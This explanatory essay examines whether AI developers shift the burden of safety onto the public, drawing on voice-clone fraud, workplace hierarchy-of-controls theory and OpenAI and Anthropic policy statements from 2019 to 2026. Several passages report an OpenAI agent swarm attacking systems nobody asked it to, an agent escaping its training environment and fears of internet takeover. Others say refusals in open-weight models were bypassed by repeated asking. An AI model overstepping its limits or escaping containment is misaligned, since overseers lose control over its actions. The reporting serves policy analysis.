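# Shifting the burden of AI safety from developers onto the public

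## What shifting the burden of safety means

Shifting the burden of AI safety means moving the work of preventing AI harms, or the losses and legal responsibility that result from them, from the companies that build AI systems to parties less able to bear them. The phrase is a criticism. Developers and many independent researchers describe some of the same measures as public education, adaptation or resilience, and argue that safeguards inside a product will never catch everything. Which description fits depends on the measure. The terms for distinguishing the two come partly from AI governance and partly from workplace safety.

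### A call in a cloned voice

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like her daughter crying for help. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak and to leave the house at once. For five hours she followed his instructions, wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several locations, until he sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. She found nobody there and called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. Del Mastro does not expect to get the money back.

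Several parties could have stopped this, beginning with whoever supplied the voice. Cloning software needs only a few seconds of speech, which a scammer can take from a video on social media. In March 2025 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which found that four of the six products it assessed lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Users of those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only had to tick a box saying they had a legal right to the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had made cloning without consent harder. Consumer Reports mentions simple precautions, such as having the speaker read out a consent script and collecting identifying information from customers. Arshad does not say which tool Del Mastro's callers used, so it is uncertain whether a consent check would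 have stopped them.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ran a contest for ways to stop voice-cloning fraud. *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) lists four winners. One is a system from the security company Pindrop for detecting cloned voices in real time. Another, OriginStory, would use sensors already in many devices to pick up signals from a speaker's throat and mouth, and then mark the recording as human. Neither helps a woman in Martinez unless someone builds it into ordinary phone calls.

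After the phone system, the firms that moved the money could have delayed the payments or questioned a customer sending several in a few hours. The next safeguard was Del Mastro herself. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor at the University of Cincinnati who studies voice and persuasion, advises families to agree on a code word that a caller must give. If everything else failed, someone could still refund the $5,400.

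### From capability to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this list, with five steps leading to damage. Someone develops an AI capability. It diffuses, meaning that it becomes available to various users. One of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or by accident. The use results in an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to their targets. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into secret files. The impact comes later, if the files belonged to an arms manufacturer and a foreign state buys them and reproduces a weapon. In Del Mastro's case, the use is the call, the initial harm is the wire transfer, and the impact is whatever the loss and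 the fright did to her afterwards.

Bernardi and colleagues then divide all possible responses into two kinds. Capability-modifying interventions, or controls at the source, act on how capabilities are developed and spread. A company might decline to build a dangerous capability, train a model to refuse certain requests, release it in stages, or cut off customers who break the terms of service. Adaptation covers all other responses, which change society to reduce the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. They compare this to climate policy, where governments can cut emissions and also adjust to the warming that happens anyway.

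There are three kinds of adaptation, which act at different points on the chain. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile to attempt. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill before the US Senate, is an attempt at this. It would threaten up to three years in prison for using a digital impersonation to defraud someone, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage after one has succeeded.

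| Measure against the cloned-voice call | Kind of intervention | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the speaker consented to the clone | Control at the source | Developer of the cloning tool |
| Prosecute impersonation fraud | Avoidance | Police and courts |
| Detect a synthetic voice during the call | Defence | Phone network or handset maker |
| Delay or question the payment | Defence | Bank or wire service |
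| Ask the caller for a code word | Defence | The family |
| Refund the money | Remedy | Whoever has to pay |

Three of these rows have the same label, though quite different people do the work. Bernardi and colleagues sort measures by when they act rather than by who must carry them out, which suits their purpose of helping policymakers think of options. Their defences against election manipulation include public awareness campaigns alongside content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from) and detection tools that platforms operate. Their defences against phishing include both staff training and limits on who can open sensitive files.

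The difference between public education and institutional defence matters more to the question of burdens than any other in the table. Public education, such as an awareness campaign, a training course or a code word, is adaptation that works only if individuals learn something and act on it. Institutional defence is adaptation that an organisation carries out on people's behalf, so that they are safer without doing anything. A leaflet about voice cloning protects only people who read it and act on it, while a bank that holds a suspicious payment protects even a customer who has never heard of voice cloning.

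The word "resilience" tends to obscure this. Bernardi and colleagues use it to mean a society's capacity to adapt. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) define it more broadly as the capacity to absorb a shock, to adapt so that fewer shocks occur, and to change who has access to resources in the face of later ones. On either definition, a country could become more resilient through better banks, better-informed citizens, or both. Simons and colleagues note that technology companies use the word in promotional material, including to support positions against regulation. They also record a possible objection that such talk makes the technology seem inevitable and passes responsibility to people downstream, who then face pressure to "adjust". They keep the term but propose measuring what companies contribute to resilience through the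 way they deploy AI agents, which puts some of the work back on the companies.

### Work, loss and legal responsibility

The "burden" of AI safety can mean the work of preventing a harm, the loss when the harm happens, or the legal responsibility for it. Any one of these can shift from developers to the public without the others.

On the day of the call, Del Mastro carried the first two burdens. She had to recognise the fraud, and she lost the money when she didn't. Legal responsibility lay with the callers, whom the Martinez police have yet to name. If the wire service had refunded her, the company would have borne the loss, but she would still have had to spot the false voice. If the family had agreed on a code word beforehand, they would have taken on more of the work, and a failure would still have cost them $5,400. Shifting one burden can lead to a shift in another, since a firm that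 must refund its customers has a reason to start checking their payments, but the second shift may not happen.

Legal responsibility can shift with no change in anyone's precautions. The tick box on the cloning sites, for example, does very little to prevent an unauthorised clone, but it records that the user, not the company, vouched for the right to the voice. Regulators can also move this burden, in either direction. By mid-2024 the FTC had proposed a rule against supplying scammers with the means to impersonate individuals, which would have reached some toolmakers. In December 2025 the agency went the other way in a related matter, as Winters (2026) notes in *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony for the Consumer Federation of America. It set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that the Federation accuses of facilitating fake reviews at scale. This reduced how far a toolmaker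 has to answer for its customers, though it did not shift anyone's losses. Winters thinks the whole problem of AI-assisted scams lies "way beyond personal responsibility", because people often have no way, and no reason, to tell whether a person or a machine produced what they are reading.

### Why training ranks low

Workplace safety specialists have faced a similar choice for much longer, and they have a standard order of preference. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, lists five levels. Elimination removes the hazard, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical. Substitution uses something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from workers with barriers or ventilation. Administrative controls change how people work, through job rotation, rest breaks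 and training. Protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last.

Training ranks fourth of the five levels, however good the course, because the lower two levels demand continuing effort from workers and supervisors and protect people only when that effort is made correctly every time. The upper three levels, which are elimination, substitution and engineering controls, limit exposure without much human action. A saw guard, for example, still protects a tired operator. Engineering controls can cost more at first but tend to be cheaper to run, especially where they protect many workers. Elimination and substitution may be the cheapest options if a designer considers them early enough.

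The order also affects what people think to ask after an accident. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* describes a chemical splashing onto a plant operator who is taking a sample. The investigators look into training, protective equipment and the sampling station, but they may never ask whether the operator needed to take the sample.

The lower levels are still useful. CDC requires protective equipment when better controls are still being developed, when they cannot reduce the exposure enough, or when nothing else is available. It objects to relying on the equipment alone when other effective controls exist. The EU's AI Act sets a comparable order for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add mitigation for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give information and,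 where appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The Act currently applies only in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

For voice cloning, elimination would mean not offering to copy real people's voices, substitution would mean offering invented ones, and a technical consent check would be an engineering control. The code word belongs with training, lower in the hierarchy. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, an employer usually controls both the hazard and the workplace, whereas a cloning company that tightens its checks has no control over its competitors. Second, scammers look for the product with the weakest check, whereas solvent fumes spread the same way whether or not a worker's mask fits. This second difference also weakens training, because scammers can look for families without a code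 word.

### Telling shifting from sharing

Sharing the burden of safety and shifting it look alike to the public, because both involve asking ordinary people to be careful. Four questions help distinguish them.

- Could the developer have applied a control at the source? If not, there was nothing to shift. Once anyone can download and modify a cloning model, for example, no company is in a position to check consent on every copy.
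- Does the downstream measure replace that control or add to it?
- Can the party receiving the job actually do it? The FTC gave its contest entries credit for matching responsibility to the "resources, information, and power" of those involved, and for keeping the burden on consumers small.
- Who pays, both for the precautions and for the failures?

For the four cloning products with only a tick box, the answers are fairly clear. A stronger control was available, since two competitors had taken steps of their own. The companies used the box instead, which left the public to rely on its own caution. Del Mastro had to judge her daughter's voice while a stranger shouted orders at her, whereas the company could have asked for consent before there was any emergency. Experience on the job is not much protection either. Arshad also recounts how a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected phishing but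 paid out HK$200 million after a video call with colleagues who were all deepfakes. Victims usually bear the losses. The companies shifted the burden when they left out the stronger check. Hyun did not shift it by recommending a code word, which is sensible advice whatever the companies do.

A seat-belt campaign is harder to classify because the same campaign can either share the burden or shift it. Where the law already obliges manufacturers to fit belts, urging people to wear them shares the burden. The campaign adds to a control at the source, the manufacturer has paid for the belt, and buckling up takes a moment and is the same action on every trip. US regulators required belts in 1967 but had realised by 1972 that people were not wearing them, according to the timeline in the LSU Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). They responded by requiring automatic belts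 or airbags by 1975, which protect a driver who does nothing. From then on, a manufacturer that offered more campaigning instead of an airbag would have been shifting the burden.

Whether a warning label shifts the burden of safety depends on whether the maker had a safer design available. Suppose a tin of solvent-based ink carries an instruction to ventilate the room, when a plant-based ink would print just as well. The maker chose a warning over the safer ink, so the print worker has to open the windows every day, and the worker's health suffers from any lapse. Courts have their own rule for choosing between a warning and a redesign, but on these four questions the maker has shifted the burden. But the plant-based ink might not hold on plastic, or might bring some new risk of its own, which CDC advises checking for before any substitution. In either case, the maker has no better ink to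 offer for that job and can fairly ask the user to ventilate the room.

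## When AI developers have asked society to adapt

AI developers have been asking society to adapt to their systems since at least 2019, but the harms they warn about have changed. The early requests concerned fake text, cloned voices and election deepfakes, and the proposed remedies included teaching people about AI. By 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was talking mostly about engineered pathogens and attacks on software, and defences that governments and companies would have to run. Later that year OpenAI and its rival Anthropic also asked for binding limits on their own work.

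### From staged release to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose, but withheld the largest version. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages while outside researchers studied the risks, and published the full model that November. The staged release was a restriction OpenAI placed on its own model, but it also gave everyone else some time to adapt.

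In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), now calls the caution "a misplaced worry", though he credits the episode with leading the company to iterative deployment. This is the practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that developer and society learn from their use. He argues that society needs time to contend with each new level of capability, understand it and decide how to respond, and he does not think this can happen while the technology stays in a laboratory.

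Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes the same belief more bluntly, reporting that OpenAI had decided the best way to achieve safety was to get the technology to many people, so that they would get used to it and quickly expose its flaws. A dispute over that approach prompted the story. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of the team working on control of superhuman AI, complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

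Researchers examined GPT-2's risks before OpenAI released the strongest version. Under iterative deployment, much of the learning happens after release, among people who use a product and people others use it on. OpenAI can still change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so it may improve its controls after someone has a bad experience, but not in time to prevent that experience.

### Voices, elections and open weights

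In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a system that could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. The company held back from a general release and also asked others to adapt. It asked banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and called for public education about deceptive AI content and for ways of tracing where a recording came from. OpenAI wanted people to know where the technology was heading whether or not it released its own version.

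Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund to support AI education and literacy among voters and vulnerable communities. Recipients included an AARP affiliate that teaches older people to use technology and the coalition behind C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media came from. The sum was small for the purpose, at less than a cent per eligible voter in the United States alone.

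In July 2024, Meta released its Llama 3.1 models, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone could download, run and modify. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside them. He expected open models to be safer against accidents because more outsiders could inspect them. He thought large institutions running AI at scale would be able to restrain individuals and small groups who deliberately misused it. He also proposed judging a model's danger against what people could already find with a search engine. Meta could not recall the weights once it had released them, so most protection after that had to come from others. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly.

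In July 2025, Altman delivered the warning about voices to banks in person at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. He said that some institutions still let customers move large sums using only a voiceprint, that AI had defeated most such checks, and that a fraud crisis was coming. He added that OpenAI was not selling an impersonation tool, but that some bad actor would release one. He was asking for an institutional defence, and banks were the obvious ones to provide it.

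Two weeks later, OpenAI began supplying open-weight models itself. In *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), it announced what it believed were the best open models in the world, able to run on a person's own computer or phone.

OpenAI's fullest policy statement of that year, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), followed on 6 November and described two possible futures. In one, AI develops like earlier technologies, slowly enough for people and ordinary policy to adjust. OpenAI thought AI at about the level of late 2025 fit this future and "should diffuse everywhere". It therefore argued that most developers, open-source models and deployments should face minimal regulation beyond existing law, and certainly not fifty different sets of state rules. In the other future, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives too fast for people and policy to adjust normally. Typical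 regulation might not help much, so companies would have to work closely with national governments, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

In both cases, OpenAI wanted an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, the field of software, encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams that developed around the internet. Nearly all of these are institutional defences. In the same document, OpenAI also called for shared safety standards among leading developers and said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it. Its request for light regulation applied to a particular level of capability.

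### From "blocking" to "resilience"

Altman spoke about biology at an event for software developers in January 2026. As Tarre (2026) reported in *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*, he said AI security needed "to move from one of blocking to one of resilience". Blocking means restricting access and filtering harmful prompts, and he did not expect it to keep working as powerful models spread. He wanted society to build defensive infrastructure rather than trust laboratories to always block what they should. Taken alone, the quoted phrase sounds like a proposal to replace blocking with resilience.

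Altman was more careful in April, when OpenAI held a public discussion of its policy blueprint on superintelligence. The transcript, OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), has the longest version of his argument. He said "classical AI safety thinking" assumed that the world would contain very few AIs, so aligning those few (getting them to do what their makers intend) would be enough. He now expected many AIs from many makers, and thought no company's good behaviour would be enough to make them all safe.

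Altman's main example was software security. A model that is good at writing code is also good at finding flaws in it, so a developer cannot easily remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. Even if every big company stopped its models from attacking software, open models with the same skill would soon follow. Defenders therefore had to use AI before attackers did, and developers could help by giving trusted defenders early access, which OpenAI was already doing. Altman imagined a power plant running software that nobody had understood for twenty years. Someone at the plant or elsewhere would have to fix it, because the maker of the AI model was in no position to.

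He applied the same logic to biology, arguing that someone would eventually use a model to develop a pathogen, whatever limits particular companies set, so the world needed detection systems and rapid treatments. He added that this "doesn't get us off the hook" on building safe systems. He also said OpenAI would have a time advantage as long as it stayed at the frontier. This is the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a few leading systems and its wide availability. Altman's version makes OpenAI's lead over its rivals part of the case for safety, which serves the company's interest in keeping that lead.

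His colleague Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher, described testing and restricting models as a layer of protection that OpenAI should keep expanding, but he also wanted society to be ready for developers who tested less. He suggested a shared database of incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation's. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI as its chief futurist, hoped that defenders could make cyberattacks too expensive to be worth attempting, and worried that people paid too little attention to biological threats to the food supply. Lagonsin (2026), in *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate*, summarised the speakers as saying that restrictions on models remain necessary but are not enough.

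Three weeks later Altman made resilience one of OpenAI's five principles. He again used the examples of a new pathogen, for which he wanted countermeasures that work against any organism, and the security of open-source software and critical infrastructure. He described resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment but wrote, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy". He said OpenAI also needed to make safe systems and might at times have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going any further. By late April, the company's written position was that adaptation adds to controls at the source, although January's slogan still implies the opposite.

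### What the OpenAI Foundation funds

Altman had promised that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the company, would put significant money into this work. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, sets out the programme. The Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, in four areas:

- Bio-resilience covers making dangerous materials and expertise harder to get, spotting outbreaks early, and protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures.
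- Cyber-resilience concentrates on important organisations that cannot afford AI-based defences, since large companies can pay for their own.
- AI model safety covers independent evaluation, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and research on alignment.
- Work on AI's impact on young people begins with independent research, to guide product design and the decisions of schools and families.

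The Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year, and to spend $25 billion "in the years ahead" on AI resilience and on life sciences and curing disease combined. Zaremba does not say how the $25 billion will be split between the two, or how the $130 million will be split among the four areas.

The programme also uses "resilience" broadly enough to include alignment research, which, if it works, controls risk at the source by changing what an AI system will do. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, use the word just as broadly. They define AI resilience as the organisations, systems and individuals that help society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI, and compare it to what made cars acceptable: seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash testing and better roads. Seat belts and crash testing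 change the car, licences change the driver, and crash barriers protect people who have never thought about them. Zaremba's history of electricity similarly combines insulated wires and circuit breakers with independent testing bodies and industry standards.

The Foundation's money counts in OpenAI's favour on the question of who pays, because a nonprofit tied to the developer is funding some precautions that would otherwise be left to governments or not taken at all. Zaremba's plan does not include compensation for people harmed by AI.

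### Asking for binding limits

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's policy requests went beyond those of the previous November. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) backed state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a federal framework that would require government evaluation of the most capable models and override state laws on the same risks. Five days later Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international body should be able to coordinate a slowdown, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". At the G7 summit in France that month, Altman told heads of government, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). In July *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by the company's head of global affairs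 (Lehane, 2026), presented the state laws as groundwork for a national standard.

The firmest change came on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. He also endorsed four more California bills, on independent assessment, AI auditors, companion chatbots for children and screening gene-synthesis orders. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. This is consistent with the November 2025 request for light regulation, which applied only to AI at about that year's level of capability.

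Lehane still made adaptation part of his argument. He cited the "defenders window" described by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, a limited period in which advanced AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before attackers get similar tools. He also wanted the new rules to cover only the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems, and warned against letting frontier safety policy turn into a policy on open weights. He argued that most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. But he expected open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available, which is why defenders would need to act quickly.

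Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic committed to at once. He then proposed common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, followed by an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He wanted the extra time spent on making models safer, so that risk prevention could keep up.

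Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the proposal because of who was making it. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 21 September, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, proposing common measurements and incident reporting across countries. Eight days later, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

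On 30 November both companies went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower frontier development. In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or release. Amodei still considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

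Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and gave human control as a reason both to build and to set limits. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal has no figure for the first limit, no inspector and no penalty. OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

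David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms secure for their own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses running many small custom models cannot. Lehane's September proposal would have partly addressed this objection by exempting small developers. VandeHei and Allen note that such exemptions are difficult because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. They also point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

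### The record by type of harm

Between 2024 and 2026, developers asked for a different mixture of measures against each kind of harm.

| Harm | Adaptation requested | Controls at the source supported |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media and fraud | AI literacy, an end to voiceprints at banks, criminal penalties | Provenance signals in generated media |
| Biology | Outbreak detection, treatments, air cleaning, gene-synthesis screening | Model evaluations, restrictions on outputs |
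| Cyber | Patching software with AI's help, incident sharing | Model evaluations, early access for trusted defenders |
| Young people | AI literacy, research for schools and families | Age checks, content safeguards, parental controls, audits |
| Loss of control | Very little | Alignment, monitoring, capability limits, slower development |

OpenAI's June agenda makes a similar distinction, with frontier risks and the safety of young people under "Safety", and deepfakes and AI literacy under "AI resilience in a changing world". The resilience heading does include one requirement for AI tools themselves, to mark the audio and video they generate.

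OpenAI's policy proposals have been consistent on young people, though how it argues when a family sues it is a separate matter. *Intelligence as a Utility* calls for safeguards from the start and quotes Lehane on not repeating "the mistakes made during the rise of social media". In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, OpenAI asks for a dedicated institute on AI safety for the young. Parents still have to find and set the parental controls, but the agenda would also require companies to check ages and submit to audits.

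Developers differ most in emphasis on biology and cyber. Amodei wrote in his November essay that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. Altman had said in January that blocking would not hold. Both can be right, because Amodei was writing about any one system and Altman about a world with many of them. Amodei also counts AI among the best tools for defence. But a legislator who had read only Amodei would probably start with a different approach from one who had read only Altman.

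### Where the appeals cluster

A developer might ask society to adapt because a capability is already available, because rivals or open models would supply it anyway, or because someone else bears the loss. The record best supports the second explanation.

The fact that the technology had already been released explains only some of these requests. OpenAI based its November 2025 request for minimal new regulation on the claim that AI at the level in question was already here, and Altman warned the banks when several companies were already selling cloned voices. In biology and cyber, however, he was talking about capabilities he expected to spread later. Giving defenders time to prepare helps only if they get it before attackers have those capabilities.

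In nearly every case, developers argue that others will supply the technology anyway. Altman said this about voice fraud and about open models that can write code, and Ecoffet said it about developers who test less. The argument does not always lead to a call for adaptation. Rivals can also build companion chatbots and superintelligence, but OpenAI has asked for common rules on those. This may be because a law can reach a few large laboratories, while nobody can supervise every downloaded copy of a model. OpenAI has itself published open-weight models and argued for protecting them from frontier regulation. Nothing suggests that the models it released in August 2025 gave attackers dangerous new skills, but they did add to the spread of open models that the company presents as unavoidable.

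Developers seem to ask society to adapt mainly when a separate person misuses the tool and could get it elsewhere. This is a judgement from a few public statements, most of them by one company, and it cannot settle anyone's motives. Another possible explanation is that developers ask this when the harm falls on third parties, and most of the cases fit. Developers ask most of society over fraud, engineered disease and cyberattacks, which mostly hurt people who never chose the product. They ask less over harm to young people, who are often their own users, and over loss of control, which would hurt developers too. The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit, because its targets were also outsiders, yet Lehane's essay, written after the attack, described stronger isolation and wider monitoring at OpenAI and supported a duty to notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into. The incident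 is consistent with the first explanation, since the agents were OpenAI's own and there was no criminal in between or rival to blame.

### Education and institutions

Public education is a small part of what developers have asked for, at least in their formal programmes. Of the initiatives described here, only the Societal Resilience Fund was mainly about public education, and its $2 million is less than a sixtieth of the sum the OpenAI Foundation was finalising for resilience in 2026. The June agenda also covers AI literacy, with teacher training and support for schools and libraries, but protection from harm is only one aim of that work, and much of it concerns using AI to learn and work.

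Most of the adaptation described in the 2026 statements would be done by institutions. Health agencies would watch for outbreaks, gene-synthesis companies would screen orders, and software maintainers would patch vulnerabilities. This is sensible, since awareness campaigns can't equip the public to do work such as screening DNA orders. The criticism that developers want the public to look after itself therefore doesn't apply to most of what OpenAI has said about biology and cybersecurity.

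It applies better to iterative deployment, which has no course or budget but still relies on many people getting used to each new system by living with it. It also applies to fraud. Altman's advice to the banks concerned voiceprints, which criminals could use to impersonate customers. That advice would not have helped Deborah Del Mastro, because the cloned voice deceived her and she sent the money herself.

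## The argument for adaptation, premise by premise

Some of the most careful defenders of adaptation have no AI models to sell. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience the main policy against catastrophic risks from AI. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain a tool that people can control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, supports a similar policy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, without assuming that progress will be slow. She was answering a proposal in 2025 to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands indefinitely.

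Their work and the developers' own statements together yield an argument with six premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities spread, whatever one developer does.
2. People can remove or bypass the safeguards in a model.
3. Restrictions block good uses along with bad ones.
4. Society learns to handle a technology only by using it.
5. Control at the source concentrates power.
6. Society can build defences in time.

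Therefore, effort should move downstream, from the models to the places where people get hurt.

Bernardi and colleagues present shorter versions of the first three premises as limits of controls at the source, and conclude that society needs adaptation as well as those controls. But "effort should move downstream" can also mean that adaptation should replace those controls, which is much harder to establish.

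### Capabilities spread

Toner points out that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any particular level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can therefore monitor the most advanced systems, since few companies can afford to build them, but they will find it much harder to stop a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, from spreading. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny because of the traces in the soil.

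Researchers usually express the spread as a lag, the time the best open-weight model takes to match an earlier score by the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI had found an average of four months in the first part of the year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

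The lag also seems to be longer for attacks on software, which are Altman's main example. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

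The premise looks sound over a year or two, but over a few months a lot depends on what particular developers do. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag would be nearly twice as long if only American companies released their weights. Z.ai itself delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

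Claims that a rival would supply the same thing also need checking case by case. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Toner described companies arguing that China would sell advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates if the United States did not. Her interviewer objected that China could not make the chips, and she agreed that the claim had nothing to do with what China could do.

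The best reply is that restraint by one company mostly changes who can get a capability easily. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, asks whether restricting access to one provider's models controls the capability or only sends some users elsewhere. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought this question was settled for cyberattacks by June. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which by his reading no longer believed that anyone could limit these skills to benign users.

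### Safeguards fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think that safeguards in models fail because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model lacks, and that this is unlikely to be fixed. An attacker trying to get into a company's network might use AI to scan social media for employees' personal details, then to write each of them a persuasive email. Marketing departments do both of these things too. Only the attacker's own software contains the plan that connects the steps. A model strict enough to stop this attacker would be useless to the marketers, and a more permissive one would help both.

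Getting round the safeguards takes even less ingenuity when a model's weights are open. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In its tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

However, this counts against open-weight models more than closed ones. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers and improve its safeguards, and AISI points out that it permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. If safeguards are weak because a developer gave up the means of enforcing them, that weakness is a poor reason to ask others to cope.

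The point about context does not hold for every product either. A model can't tell a phishing email from a sales pitch, but a voice-cloning company can check whether the speaker consented. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose training models to refuse, which they say creates friction for casual attackers, but they argue that the main defences have to be elsewhere.

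### Restrictions block good uses

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers train models to refuse to look for flaws in software, defenders lose the help while motivated attackers train their own tools. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, cites encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring built-in government access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

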